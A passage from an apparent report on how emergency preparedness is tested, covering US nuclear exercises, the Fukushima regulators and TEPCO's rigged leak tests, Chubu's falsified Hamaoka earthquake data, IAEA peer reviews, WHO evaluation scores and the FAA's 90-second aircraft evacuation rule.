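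From 1987, new rules let the NRC license a plant based on the company's own emergency plan, on the assumption that governments would do their best to help in a real accident. After a second exercise in 1988, FEMA gave a favourable finding, and the NRC granted Shoreham a full-power licence in April 1989. By then LILCO had agreed with the state to close the plant, which never operated commercially.

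Neither exercise could show how the county's real police and officials would have performed. But the dispute led to an unusually thorough review, because the county's lawyers had every reason to look for failures, whereas in an ordinary exercise both the plant and the local governments want to pass.

The programme's guidance continued to cover possible boycotts. In 2001 FEMA still had an exercise objective for a plant to demonstrate its own response if the governments declined to take part. FEMA's *Radiological Emergency Preparedness Program Manual* (2015) has a section on governments that do not participate.

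### Emergencies that always ended the same way

Experienced participants could often guess how an exercise would end. Under the planning standard, every exercise was supposed to simulate a release of radiation serious enough to need a response outside the plant. In 2001 the NRC's staff suggested that a scenario could instead have radioactive material build up inside the containment building without escaping, but FEMA thought a release tested responders better. Scenarios therefore continued to escalate to a General Emergency, and participants could prepare for the next step before the evidence justified it.

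A joint task force wanted to make exercises more realistic and less predictable. It proposed that some scenarios should escalate quickly, some should stop short of a General Emergency and some should involve no release. It also wanted to add armed attacks to the scenarios and vary the weather. In 2008 it presented these ideas to 612 people, most from state and local government, at 20 meetings. FEMA/NRC's *Summary of Focus Group Stakeholder Comments* (2008) records 1,557 comments.

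Some participants agreed that players learned bad habits from the existing scenarios. If every exercise reaches a General Emergency, players may work through a checklist instead of responding to events. They may also come to expect every real accident to go that far, although an accident that stops at a Site Area Emergency is quite realistic.

The main objection was that a milder scenario leaves out much of what responders need to practise. Many decisions about evacuation and public information come up only in a General Emergency. Local agencies have high staff turnover, so a person who misses the full sequence in one exercise may leave before the next one. The task force could fill the gap with separate drills or interviews, but an interview shows only that someone can describe the task.

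Other participants pointed out that requiring varied scenarios can make exercises predictable. If each cycle must include one attack and one accident without a release, players can work out which scenarios remain. Players would also recognize an armed attack scenario if unusually large numbers of police arrived.

The disagreement comes partly from using the same exercise to train people and to test them. For training, it makes sense to cover every task in the plan. A test should also show whether people can recognise when a task is unnecessary, but that is hard to test if the script always requires the task.

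Some responders told the FEMA/NRC task force that it would be unfair to evaluate them during a simulated natural disaster, because help from neighbouring areas might not be available. The possible lack of help is a strong reason to include disasters in exercises, as the 2011 earthquake and tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi showed. The NRC later stated that most plants already included natural or destructive events in their drills and exercises. The campaign group NIRS (the Nuclear Information and Resource Service) asked for the evidence, including any examples with tornadoes or with ice storms that would block roads.

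The NRC changed its rules in November 2011. Scenarios must now avoid training players to expect certain events. Over an eight-year cycle, a plant's exercises must include an attack, an accident with little or no release, and a scenario that starts at, or quickly reaches, one of the two highest emergency classes. Players can no longer assume that every exercise will end in a large release. But they can still make an educated guess about which required scenarios are left, because exercises are held every two years and a cycle has only about four.

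### Recent results and proposed changes

Recent NRC assessments have found few plants with significant problems. *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance* (Davies, 2026) reports that five reactors were in the second of five performance categories for 2025, which brings extra inspection. The assessment covers overall safety and security, so about 5% is not the failure rate for emergency exercises. FEMA reports separately on local responders for each exercise. According to HSToday, it sends its evaluation to the NRC within 90 days and publishes the report after about 120 days.

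The five reactors included both units at Watts Bar in Tennessee, where a preparedness problem had led to a White finding. According to NRC's *Watts Bar Nuclear Plant, Units 1 and 2*, the company had not adequately dealt with broken loudspeakers in the public address system, so the plant had lost an emergency function that the rules require. With the loudspeakers broken, some workers might not have heard a warning in an emergency.

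No American nuclear power plant has declared a General Emergency since Three Mile Island, so the programme has never been tested by a real one, as emergency diesel generators are when a plant loses power. Responders gain relevant experience from hurricanes and chemical spills, but these would not show whether they could manage an evacuation while measuring a radioactive plume.

The NRC is reducing some of its routine checks. It plans to inspect emergency preparedness every two years and to do everything except the exercise evaluation remotely. Inspectors can read training records remotely, but they would be less likely to notice a broken loudspeaker. The biennial exercise would become even more important because it is when preparedness inspectors would see the staff and equipment in person.

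In July 2026 the NRC (2026) also proposed a much broader revision of its reactor rules. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that any plant could choose performance-based preparedness rules, which currently apply to small modular reactors and certain other designs. These rules put less emphasis on prescribed plans and more on what the plant can demonstrate. The requirement for reasonable assurance would remain. Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) says the agency expected to issue the final rule in December.

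Judging plants by performance could produce better evidence if the tests are hard enough. An NRC research report had already suggested a similar approach for local responders, in which regulators would examine plans and training only if a jurisdiction could not demonstrate adequate performance. But relying on performance makes the choice of scenario and the scoring more important, and a plant that holds few drills may have too few results for a meaningful percentage.

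The proposal would also make it easier to match the size of a plant's emergency planning zone to the risk from that plant. The industry had asked the NRC to let large reactors use such site-specific zones. FEMA would have fewer local governments to evaluate in a smaller zone, and if the zone ended at the plant's fence, there might be no FEMA exercise. It is far from clear that a large reactor could justify a zone that small. If one did, the case for ending its offsite exercises would depend on the calculation that no accident could require a response beyond the fence.

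## Fukushima Daiichi and a regulator that did not test the claims

Japan's nuclear safety rules before 2011 also depended on a judgement about which accidents were possible. Plants did not have to prepare for a long loss of electricity because regulators and power companies had agreed that it was too unlikely. Such a loss began on 11 March 2011 at Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) plant on the Pacific coast.

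A magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The three operating reactors shut down, and the emergency diesel generators started, as they had in tests. About 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the tsunami reached Unit 1 just before 15:37. The water disabled generators, switchgear and many of the batteries, and only one generator, an air-cooled one at Unit 6, could still supply power. Three reactor cores melted. An ordinary start test takes place in a dry building, so it could not have revealed this common-cause failure.

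### A regulator inside the energy ministry

The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated the plant. The government created NISA in 2001 inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), as a special agency attached to the ministry's energy agency. Both the ministry and its energy agency promoted nuclear power.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, sent a team to review NISA in 2007. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) reports that NISA had about 350 people working on nuclear safety and that government rules moved them to a new job every two or three years. One group of staff had joined METI after university and expected to work in several of its departments. An official who was strict with a power company could therefore be moved to an office whose staff wanted the company's reactors to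 run.

Two other bodies were meant to strengthen the checks. A support organisation with about 460 staff carried out many inspections for NISA. The Nuclear Safety Commission, which had about 110 staff and reported to the Cabinet Office, wrote safety guides and double-checked NISA's licensing work.

After the accident, the National Diet of Japan, the country's parliament, appointed an independent investigation commission (NAIIC), which interviewed more than 1,100 people. In its 2012 report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission*, the commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO.

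NAIIC concluded that Japan's regulators had been captured, meaning that the power companies they regulated had come to control them. This can happen without bribery, when a regulator depends on an industry for technical knowledge, shares its belief that the technology is safe, or employs people who hope to work in it later. The commission found that the regulators would ask the power companies what they wanted before introducing a rule. The companies knew more than the regulators and lobbied through their trade federation. They had a strong motive to resist new safety rules, which could force them to stop a reactor for expensive work and could help residents who were suing to close it.

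### Dangers the regulators set aside

The clearest evidence concerns the loss of power. The Nuclear Safety Commission's 1990 design guide did not require plants to prepare for a long blackout, on the assumption that the grid would return quickly or backup power would be enough (The Japan Times, *Long term power loss not foreseen in nuclear guidelines*, 2011).

A working group that included employees of TEPCO and another utility, Kansai Electric, began to reconsider this in 1991. In October 1992 the commission's secretariat asked the utilities to "write a composition" on why plants need not plan for blackouts longer than 30 minutes, according to The Japan Times' *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012). TEPCO replied that its plants would be safe enough if properly managed, and cited the reliability of its emergency power sources. The working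 group put TEPCO's text into its report, and the guide did not change. The documents became public only in June 2012, when Haruki Madarame, the commission's chairman, apologised for the companies' part in the drafting.

The secretariat had already reached its conclusion when it asked for arguments to support it. It could instead have asked each plant to demonstrate how long the plant could cool a reactor without power. American regulators had required plants to analyse this since 1988.

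The tsunami estimates followed a similar course. In 2002 a government earthquake panel warned that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used this forecast to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. The plant's official design allowed for about 6 metres, and the ground around Units 1 to 4 was 10 metres above sea level. Managers asked for more research instead of starting work on defences. Criminal investigations and trials later exposed this decision. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) treats it as a deliberate deferral. TEPCO did not give NISA the figure until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

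NISA could see the problem without that figure. NAIIC found that both NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had taken no measures against this risk, but gave no specific instructions.

In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission began to revise its emergency guidance to match the IAEA's, which recommended a zone close to each plant that people would leave before any release of radiation. NISA objected, partly because it feared the change would alarm residents, and the commission backed down. Japan's emergency planning zones stayed at 8 to 10 km. In 2011 the government extended its evacuation order from 3 km to 20 km in less than a day, so officials had to evacuate many people for whom no plan existed.

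### The leak test that TEPCO rigged

Government inspectors did watch some tests in person. In 1991 and 1992 they tested the containment of Unit 1, the vessel that should hold in radioactive material if the reactor is damaged. In such a test, staff pressurise the vessel, seal it and measure how quickly the pressure falls. The limit for Unit 1 was a loss of 0.45% a day. The true rate was 2%, according to Modern Power Systems' *Tepco manipulated test results*, but the inspectors saw 0.12%.

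During the 1991 test, plant staff could not keep the pressure up. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, drawing on TEPCO's account, reported that five TEPCO employees decided to inject compressed air and ordered workers from the contractor Hitachi to do it. The injected air replaced the air that was escaping, so the pressure barely fell. TEPCO's *Interim Findings of the Investigation Team*, by five outside lawyers, confirmed that the air came through two of the plant's ordinary compressed-air systems. In 1992 staff injected air again and also fitted a stopper board to a pipe to block the leak.

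Inspectors witnessed this test and probably read the result correctly, but TEPCO's staff controlled the pipes that led into the vessel. To catch the fraud, the inspectors would have had to trace those pipes and confirm that every air supply was shut off. The result also did not look suspicious, because it was about a quarter of its limit, whereas the false pollution readings in Gujarat clustered just below the legal limit.

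The fraud stayed hidden for about ten years. After a fatal accident at a nuclear fuel factory in 1999, Japan created a legal channel for nuclear workers to report wrongdoing to the regulator. A man who had inspected the plant for General Electric, the reactor's designer, reported that TEPCO had falsified other inspection records. That scandal became public in August 2002, and TEPCO's president and chairman resigned the next month. The rigged leak tests came out during the investigations that followed.

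The lawyers found no fraud in later leak tests at Unit 1 or in more than 200 tests at TEPCO's other reactors, but for the other reactors they relied mainly on surveys by TEPCO and the plant manufacturer. NISA decided to shut Unit 1 for a year because of the false result. *Tepco reactor faces one-year suspension* describes this as the longest suspension ever imposed on a commercial reactor. Inspectors still had no right to inspect whenever they chose.

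### Drills for a smaller accident

The government held a large nuclear emergency drill every year. NAIIC found that the scenarios left out severe accidents and accidents combined with natural disasters, and that the drills had become a formality. American exercises at the time had nearly the opposite fault, since they almost always ended in a large release of radioactive material.

The drills also depended on a building that could not be used in the real accident. Under the national plan, officials from the government, the prefecture, the towns and TEPCO would run the response together from an off-site centre, which for Fukushima Daiichi was about 5 km from the plant. The earthquake cut the centre's power and most of its communications, and many of the people who should have gone there never arrived. The building had no filters to keep radioactive particles out, so the staff had to leave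 for Fukushima City on 15 March. Another ministry had recommended in 2009 that NISA improve radiation protection at such centres, but NISA had not fitted the filters.

The plant's operators had little practice with equipment that mattered in a blackout. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that needs no pumps. Steam from the reactor flows through pipes in a tank of cold water, condenses and runs back to the reactor by gravity. But the valves on those pipes need electricity. When the tsunami cut the power, the control system closed them, as it would if a pipe had broken. The operators also lost the lights that would have shown the valves' positions.

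Nobody on the shift had used the condenser before that day. Steam pouring from the tank's vents would have shown anyone outside that it was working, but the operators had never seen what that looked like. Managers in the plant's emergency centre believed for hours that Unit 1 still had cooling, while its core was overheating. The Science Council of Japan concluded that TEPCO could not keep the condenser working, mainly because it had not prepared for a long loss of power. Occasional live practice might have helped staff recognise the failure sooner, though it would not have protected the batteries.

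### What foreign regulators found in 2007

The IAEA's review was the best chance for outsiders to notice these weaknesses. At Japan's request, ten senior regulators from nine countries and IAEA staff spent six days in the country in June 2007. They studied a self-assessment by NISA, interviewed officials and observed an inspection at a power plant. The IAEA described such a review as a way for regulators to learn from one another, "neither an inspection nor an audit". The 2007 review covered laws, licensing and inspections, but not emergency preparedness.

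The team discovered several of the faults that mattered four years later:

- Inspectors could enter a plant at any time, but the law let them inspect only during set periods. At other times they sometimes depended on a "gentlemen's agreement" with the operator. The team recommended that they have authority to inspect at any time.
- No regulations covered accidents worse than a plant's design allowed for, because Japan considered its preventive measures sufficient. Companies prepared for severe accidents voluntarily. The team suggested that NISA continue to develop a systematic approach to them.
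- Incidents at foreign plants usually led to no action in Japan until something similar happened there.

The team was much less critical of NISA's position inside METI. It judged NISA "effectively independent" of the energy agency and only suggested that the law could make this clearer. NAIIC, which had more time and access to internal documents, later reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In six days, the team could read about NISA's legal powers but was unlikely to learn what NISA asked companies to write for it.

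Even the team's accurate criticism had little effect. In 2016 Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator, said Japan had never acted on the 2007 advice about inspections, according to *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016).

### Capture, culture or an honest mistake

Regulatory capture explains the 1992 request to the utilities very well. It also explains why NISA did not order any work on the tsunami risk it knew about. But NISA did not always defer to the industry. It shut Unit 1 for a year after the leak-test fraud, and the IAEA's team had the impression that it tended to "direct and overrule" operators instead of listening to them. A possible explanation is that NISA was strict about details and past misconduct but avoided questions whose answers might have forced a plant to close.

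Other explanations stress organisational culture. In the English edition of the commission's report, its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, blamed habits such as obedience, reluctance to question authority and loyalty to the group. Okuyama, writing for a later commission, urges people to resist unspoken pressure and speak up when something worries them. Culture helps to explain why engineers with a 15.7-metre estimate did not go over their managers' heads. It explains the regulators' choices less well, because it would apply to almost any Japanese institution, including those that handled the disaster well. Blaming culture can also excuse the individuals who made the decisions.

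The remaining possibility is that competent people made an honest mistake about a rare event. Japan's grid was very reliable, experts disagreed about the 2002 earthquake forecast, and the 15.7-metre figure came from a trial calculation. In March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former TEPCO executives charged with negligence. But a regulator can demand precautions on much weaker evidence than a criminal conviction requires. In *Why was Introduction of Station Blackout Regulation Late?*, Miyasaka, formerly of Japan's atomic energy research institute, points out that experts had warned about earthquakes and tsunamis earlier.

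An honest mistake could explain the 1990 guide, but it explains the later record less well. Regulators who were sincerely unsure about the danger would have had a reason to test for it, and they repeatedly chose not to. Regulatory capture seems the best explanation for that choice, while culture seems more important inside TEPCO.

### The new regulator

In September 2012 Japan replaced both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), an independent commission attached to the environment ministry, which doesn't promote nuclear power. Its 2013 safety standards made preparations for severe accidents compulsory and also applied to existing plants. Emergency planning now extends to about 30 km from a plant.

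An IAEA team reviewed the NRA in January 2016. It found that the new regulator had "demonstrated independence and transparency" but needed more technical competence, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator* (2016). Inspections were still a weakness. In 2020 a follow-up team found that Japan had strengthened them, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA notes strengthened safety inspections in Japan*. A new system that year gave inspectors free access to plants, 13 years after the IAEA first recommended it.

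The NRA has shown that it can refuse the industry. In November 2024 it rejected a restart application for the first time, because the company could not rule out an active fault under Unit 2 of the Tsuruga plant. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and 15 had restarted by September 2026.

### False earthquake data at Hamaoka

Hamaoka, Chubu Electric's only nuclear plant, lies in the area where experts expect a very large earthquake along the Nankai Trough. The company shut it down in 2011 at the government's request. It then applied for the safety reviews required for a restart, for Unit 4 in 2014 and Unit 3 in 2015.

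For these reviews, Chubu had to estimate the strongest shaking the plant might experience. Pumps, generators and cooling pipes must survive that shaking to be usable in an emergency. Computer models produce different seismic waves depending on the assumptions and random inputs. Chubu told the NRA that it generated 20 waves and chose the one closest to their average as representative.

A committee of outside lawyers found that employees had first picked the wave they wanted, then chosen 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Nuclear Engineering International reported that the company had asked a contractor to select favourable data from more than 1,000 data points, and in some cases from nearly 30,000.

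This method can distort a result substantially. For example, if the strength of the simulated shaking follows a bell curve, the 20 gentlest of 1,000 waves will typically average about 2.4 standard deviations below the mean of all 1,000. If a company submitted only those 20, the wave closest to their average would pass as representative, and a reviewer who saw no others would find no error in the arithmetic.

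The NRA found nothing wrong. In September 2023 it broadly accepted a maximum earthquake acceleration of 1,200 gal (slightly more than the acceleration due to gravity), as Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric May Have Underestimated N-Plant Quake Risks* (2026) reports. It learned of the fraud from an outside tip in February 2025. Senior managers had dismissed concerns that employees raised inside the company in 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026).

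The cheating continued after the NRA's staff began to question the company in May 2025. Chubu collected and rewrote data after the fact for 69 of the 225 sets under investigation, according to Adnkronos' *Chubu Electric Suspected of N-Plant Data Fraud Cover-Up* (2026). The lawyers' committee confirmed misconduct in at least 208 of the 225, and the records for the other 17 were too incomplete to judge.

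The NRA's weakness was that it reviewed a calculation whose inputs the company controlled, much as the inspectors at Unit 1 had watched a gauge while TEPCO controlled the air supply. Regulatory capture explains this case poorly. The NRA was independent and pursued the company once it had the tip. The falsification began by about 2012, the year the NRA was founded, and the committee traced it to pressure from senior managers over delays to the restart.

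The NRA could have made this fraud much harder by choosing the random inputs itself, or by having an independent team repeat a sample of the calculations from the start. Either would have taken far less work than a review that lasted more than a decade.

Chubu announced in September 2026 that it would withdraw its applications, and its president and chairman resigned. In November it disciplined seven former executives, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). The NRA's staff have since put the case in the most serious of four categories, according to Japanese media cited in 张's *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别* (2026). A penalty was expected by the end of the year.

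## Peer review of national preparedness

The IAEA's 2007 review of Japan's regulator left out emergency preparedness. The agency has a separate service for that, the Emergency Preparedness Review (EPREV), in which foreign specialists examine how a whole country would respond to a nuclear or radiological emergency. The IAEA has run these missions since 1999. They are voluntary, and any member state can request one.

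### How a mission works

The government first sends the IAEA a formal request, then rates its own arrangements in an online system called EPRIMS. The IAEA's *Emergency Preparedness Review (EPREV) Guidelines* (2018) set out six possible ratings for each requirement, from fully met to no arrangement and no initiative to create one. If the ratings show large gaps, the IAEA may postpone the mission and help the country build its capacity first. Postponing is a sensible use of the experts' time, but it means the countries reviewed are not a representative sample. The visiting team doesn't check the ratings one by one.

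The IAEA and the host meet at least six months before the mission to agree on its scope, schedule and sites. The team normally has a leader, an IAEA coordinator and up to six reviewers, whom the IAEA recruits in consultation with the host. At least two months before the mission, the host sends its laws, emergency plans, exercise reports and latest self-assessment.

The reviewers compare this material with GSR Part 7, the international safety standard for nuclear and radiological emergencies, published in 2015. They use 25 of its 26 requirements, because the other concerns international organisations. Four cover the groundwork, such as assessing hazards. Fourteen cover tasks in an emergency, such as warning the public and treating the injured, and seven cover the staff, plans and training behind those tasks. Many oblige a government to have certain arrangements, and a reviewer can confirm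 that these exist without seeing them work.

A mission lasts 6 to 12 days. Reviewers interview officials and visit sites such as emergency centres and training facilities. The IAEA tells reviewers that interviews "are not interrogations" and advises against recording them. Reviewers discuss possible findings with the officials concerned, and the host's coordinator may sit in on the team's daily meeting. These practices probably make officials more candid and more likely to accept criticism, but they also give officials several chances to persuade the reviewers to drop a finding before it reaches the final report.

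The reviewers sort their conclusions into three grades:

- A recommendation means that an arrangement is inconsistent with GSR Part 7.
- A suggestion means that an arrangement falls short of the IAEA's more detailed guides, or meets the requirement but could be better.
- A good practice is something that other countries could copy.

The host receives an agreed draft on the mission's last day and the final report about 12 weeks later. The IAEA publishes the report after another 90 days unless the government objects in writing. The government writes an action plan, and a smaller team normally returns two to four years after the mission to check progress.

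### Slovenia's 31 findings

Slovenia has one nuclear power plant, at Krško. An EPREV team visited the country in November 2017 and made 19 recommendations and 12 suggestions. It found that some emergency workers had no personal dosimeters, which measure the radiation dose a person receives. Evacuation time estimates dated from 2008, and the government had no arrangements for handling large volumes of radioactive waste.

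Six people returned for five days in October 2022. The IAEA's *Follow-up to the Peer Appraisal of the Arrangements in Slovenia* goes through all 31 findings, with these results:

| Status in October 2022 | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closed because of actions taken | 18 | Fire, police and medical services now had dosimeters |
| Closed because of progress and confidence that Slovenia would finish | 10 | The waste store had a radiation monitor, but some equipment for it was missing |
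| Still open | 3 | Slovenia had not completed arrangements for ending an emergency |

The Government of Slovenia's *Report of the EPREV follow-up mission on preparedness and response* (2023) counts 28 of the 31 tasks as completed, or about 90%. The reviewers closed only 18 of them, or 58% of all tasks, because of actions already taken. They closed the other ten because they were confident that the work would be completed.

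Six of the ten findings depended at least partly on a new national emergency plan, which was still a draft. For example, Slovenia could not finish analysing whether its responders had enough staff until it had approved the plan, but the reviewers closed both findings on staffing. They also closed the finding on the waste store, although staff there could not yet test the new monitor's alarm.

Sometimes the only "action taken" was writing a document. In 2019 the Slovenian Nuclear Safety Administration, the country's nuclear regulator, issued a procedure for letting residents return briefly to an evacuated area. The reviewers closed the related finding even though no exercise had tested it.

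They had much better evidence on another point. In 2017 the reviewers worried that the regulator might be slow to activate its own emergency centre. The regulator then held 11 unannounced exercises, some of them on weekends or holidays, and found that it needed about an hour to activate its team. The regulator reported these results itself, but it tested under conditions that the American nuclear exercises mostly avoid. If the team met the same time limit in all 11 exercises, the 95% upper bound on its chance of missing that limit next time would be 24%.

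The follow-up team did not see the national system in action. Slovenia's last national nuclear exercise, in 2019, was a tabletop exercise, and the next was due in November 2022, the month after the team left.

### What reviewers can and cannot do

The IAEA cannot make a government act on a finding. The host sends its action plan to the agency for information only and decides for itself how to fix each problem. A government can also ignore good advice for years, as Japan did with the IAEA's 2007 advice on inspections.

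Reviewers can't arrive unannounced either. Canada requested a mission in February 2017 and received it in June 2019, according to the Government of Canada's *International Atomic Energy Agency Emergency Preparedness Review Mission to Canada*. It submitted a self-assessment in early 2018 and an updated one in March 2019, according to a timeline from the Canadian nuclear regulator (CNSC, 2020). The long preparation may have improved the country's readiness, because it made dozens of organisations examine their own plans, but it also gave them ample time to make those plans look better before the reviewers arrived.

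Reviewers seldom watch an exercise. The IAEA discourages holding one during a mission unless both sides have agreed in advance, because it would strain the host and take time from interviews. That is reasonable for such a short visit, but it means reviewers rely mostly on documents and interviews. They also don't examine the emergency arrangements inside a nuclear power plant, which a different IAEA service covers.

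Governments can nevertheless present a mission as proof of readiness. *Canada's response*, from the Government of Canada, states that the 2019 mission confirmed the country "is ready to respond to a domestic nuclear emergency". The mission also made six recommendations and six suggestions, one of which was to consider analysing the minimum resources that response organisations need. A follow-up team closed all 12 findings in 2023, some because it was confident Canada would finish the work or because the finding was no longer relevant.

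Peer review is better at finding what a country has forgotten to plan for. The teams in Canada and Slovenia both found weak arrangements for ending an emergency, disposing of radioactive waste outside the plant and responding to an accident caused by an attack. Both also questioned whether organisations had analysed their staffing needs. A later mission to Latvia also stressed the need for enough qualified staff, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA reviews Latvia's safety framework*. A reviewer can ask who would handle contaminated soil three months after an accident, a stage that an exercise lasting a day or two would probably never reach.

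The IAEA warns readers not to use the number of findings to measure preparedness or compare countries. The advice is sound because missions differ in scope and one finding may matter far more than another. It also means that a mission produces no overall score to check against later events.

### ConvEx-3, a test of performance

The IAEA tests performance separately, in its ConvEx-3 series of international exercises. The latest simulated a severe accident at Romania's Cernavodă plant on 24 and 25 June 2025. It lasted 36 hours and involved over 75 countries and 10 international organisations, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025). Any organisation that took part for the full 36 hours probably had to hand over between shifts, which American nuclear exercises rarely test.

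Much of the exercise concerned communication across borders. Under two international conventions, a country that has a nuclear accident must notify others that might be affected, and countries can ask one another for help. Lithuania's nuclear regulator, VATESI, followed the simulated accident, analysed it and prepared information for other participants. The Nuclear Energy Agency, part of the OECD, was to survey what governments outside Romania had decided to do. The exercise could show whether messages from all these bodies arrived in time and were consistent with one another.

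PreventionWeb's *Strengthening global nuclear emergency preparedness* reported that the IAEA opened registration on 14 and 15 May for an exercise at Cernavodă. The exercise took place in June, so participants knew about it weeks in advance. A complete surprise would hardly be practical with so many countries involved, but the organisers could announce a period of several weeks and keep the start time within it secret.

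On the day the exercise ended, the IAEA announced that it had "successfully concluded". The NEA and the other organisations were still analysing the results and identifying gaps afterwards, so the announcement can't have been based on a full assessment of how well they performed.

There have been only six ConvEx-3 exercises since 2005, each with one host and one scenario. Hungary combined peer review with an exercise. It received an EPREV mission in 2016, hosted ConvEx-3 in 2017 and later had a follow-up mission. Nuclear Engineering International reported that after the follow-up, an IAEA director cited the exercise as a practical example of Hungary's arrangements at work. When the review comes first, reviewers can point out missing arrangements before an exercise tests the existing ones.

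### Health preparedness scores and COVID-19

Severe nuclear accidents are too rare to show whether peer reviewers judge countries correctly. Public health offers a better check. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs Joint External Evaluations (JEEs), in which a country scores itself from 1 to 5 on indicators of its ability to prevent, detect and respond to health emergencies. Visiting experts then review the evidence and agree on final scores with national officials. A few years after the first evaluations, COVID-19 struck nearly every country that had received one.

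WHO originally relied on self-reports. The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement adopted in 2005, require countries to develop core capacities and report on them every year. According to *Analyzing self-evaluation capacity scores related to infectious disease control*, countries at first responded unsatisfactorily to this duty, and WHO introduced the external evaluations in 2016 after a series of outbreaks.

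The early evidence was encouraging. The same article cites a study of disease outbreaks between 2010 and 2016, in which a 10% increase in core capacity scores was associated with 14% to 20% fewer outbreaks that crossed borders. Jain, Sharp and colleagues (2022) note in *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* that earlier studies had also linked higher JEE scores to fewer deaths from communicable diseases. Richer countries tend to have both better scores and healthier people, so neither result shows that the capacities prevented the outbreaks or deaths.

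*Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* uses multiple regression to compare the evaluation scores that 96 countries received between 2016 and 2019 with their later COVID-19 infections and fatality rates. The countries averaged 2.70 overall, scoring highest (3.23) on detection and lowest (2.30) on a group of other areas that includes readiness for radiation emergencies. The scores were of limited use in predicting COVID-19 outcomes, but higher scores were associated with lower mortality from other infectious diseases.

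Chance alone is unlikely to have hidden a strong relationship. In a simple comparison of 96 independent countries, an observed correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation between about -0.2 and 0.2. Bias is a more serious concern.

One source of bias is how countries count deaths. A country needs laboratories and a good reporting system to identify COVID-19 deaths, and both also raise its JEE score. Suppose two countries each lose 200 people per 100,000. If one records 90% of the deaths and the other 30%, they will report 180 and 60, and the country with the better health system will appear to have three times the death rate. Researchers can partly avoid this by using excess mortality, the number of deaths above the level expected in normal times, but many poor countries don't register enough deaths to measure it accurately.

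Age is another problem, because COVID-19 was far more dangerous to older people and high-scoring countries tend to have older populations. Jain and colleagues therefore adjusted for age, as well as for national wealth, health spending and access to health care. Such adjustments are necessary, but they can remove part of the effect that the researchers want to measure. For example, holding health spending constant does this if a country bought its laboratories with its health budget.

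These objections make the weak COVID-19 result less damaging to the evaluations, but they do not show that the scores work. The scores were also up to four years old when the pandemic began, and they described capacities, while the outcome also depended on whether governments used them and whether the public cooperated. The 96-country study found stronger links between COVID-19 outcomes and progress on hunger, education and employment. Some of those links could be coincidences, since researchers who test many indicators after the event will usually find a few that fit. A JEE score seems to give some indication of how a country handles familiar diseases, but rather little of how it will handle a new pandemic.

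WHO revised the evaluation tool in 2022 to reflect lessons from COVID-19. It also began piloting the Universal Health and Preparedness Review, a voluntary scheme in which governments examine one another's preparedness at a higher political level. In 2024 its member states amended the International Health Regulations, adding a new pandemic alert level and requiring each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the rules. WHO also encourages countries to run simulation exercises and review their performance after real emergencies, but only the annual self-report is compulsory.

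## Aircraft evacuation, demonstrated or calculated

Aviation regulators can watch a full evacuation, whereas peer reviewers seldom see a country's emergency services at work. Before a new airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer must show that everyone on board could reach the ground within 90 seconds. The manufacturer can fill the aircraft with volunteers and time their evacuation, or calculate the time from earlier tests.

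### The 90-second rule

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first required evacuation tests in 1965, giving airlines two minutes to empty an aircraft. In 1967 it extended the requirement to manufacturers, for aircraft with more than 44 passenger seats, and set the limit at 90 seconds, according to its guide to the rule, *Emergency Evacuation Demonstrations* (2012). Better escape slides had made the shorter time possible.

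The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix J to Part 25* sets the conditions:

- The test takes place in near darkness. Once it begins, only the aircraft's emergency lighting may add to the light.
- Evacuees may use only one exit from each pair, so half of the paired exits stay shut.
- The volunteers must be in normal health. At least 40% must be female, at least 35% over 50, and at least 15% both. They also carry three life-size dolls that stand in for infants.
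- Bags, blankets and pillows lie in the aisles as minor obstacles.
- Nobody may rehearse, and nobody may have taken part in a similar test in the previous six months.

Participants know the day of the test but not when it will start or which exits will work. The test starts when the cabin lights go out. The manufacturer brings more flight attendants than it needs so that the FAA can pick the crew, and FAA observers stand in the cabin and outside the exits. These measures make an evacuation test much harder to rig than a black-start test, which the generator's owner schedules and runs itself.

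The clock stops when the last person, crew included, is on the ground. A manufacturer that fails the test must find and correct the cause before repeating it with different people. It may also be able to accept a lower seating capacity. If only 420 of 440 passengers get out in time, the FAA can approve a capacity of up to 420.

### 873 people in 78 seconds

Airbus tested the evacuation of the A380, a double-deck aircraft and the largest airliner in the world, in Hamburg on 26 March 2006. All 853 passengers, 18 cabin crew and two pilots got out in 78 seconds, using three slides on the upper deck and five on the lower, according to Rosenkrans (2008), in *Full-Scale Insights (Expanded Version)*. That is an average of about 11 people per second, or one every 0.7 seconds at each of the eight doors, including the time taken to open the doors and inflate the slides.

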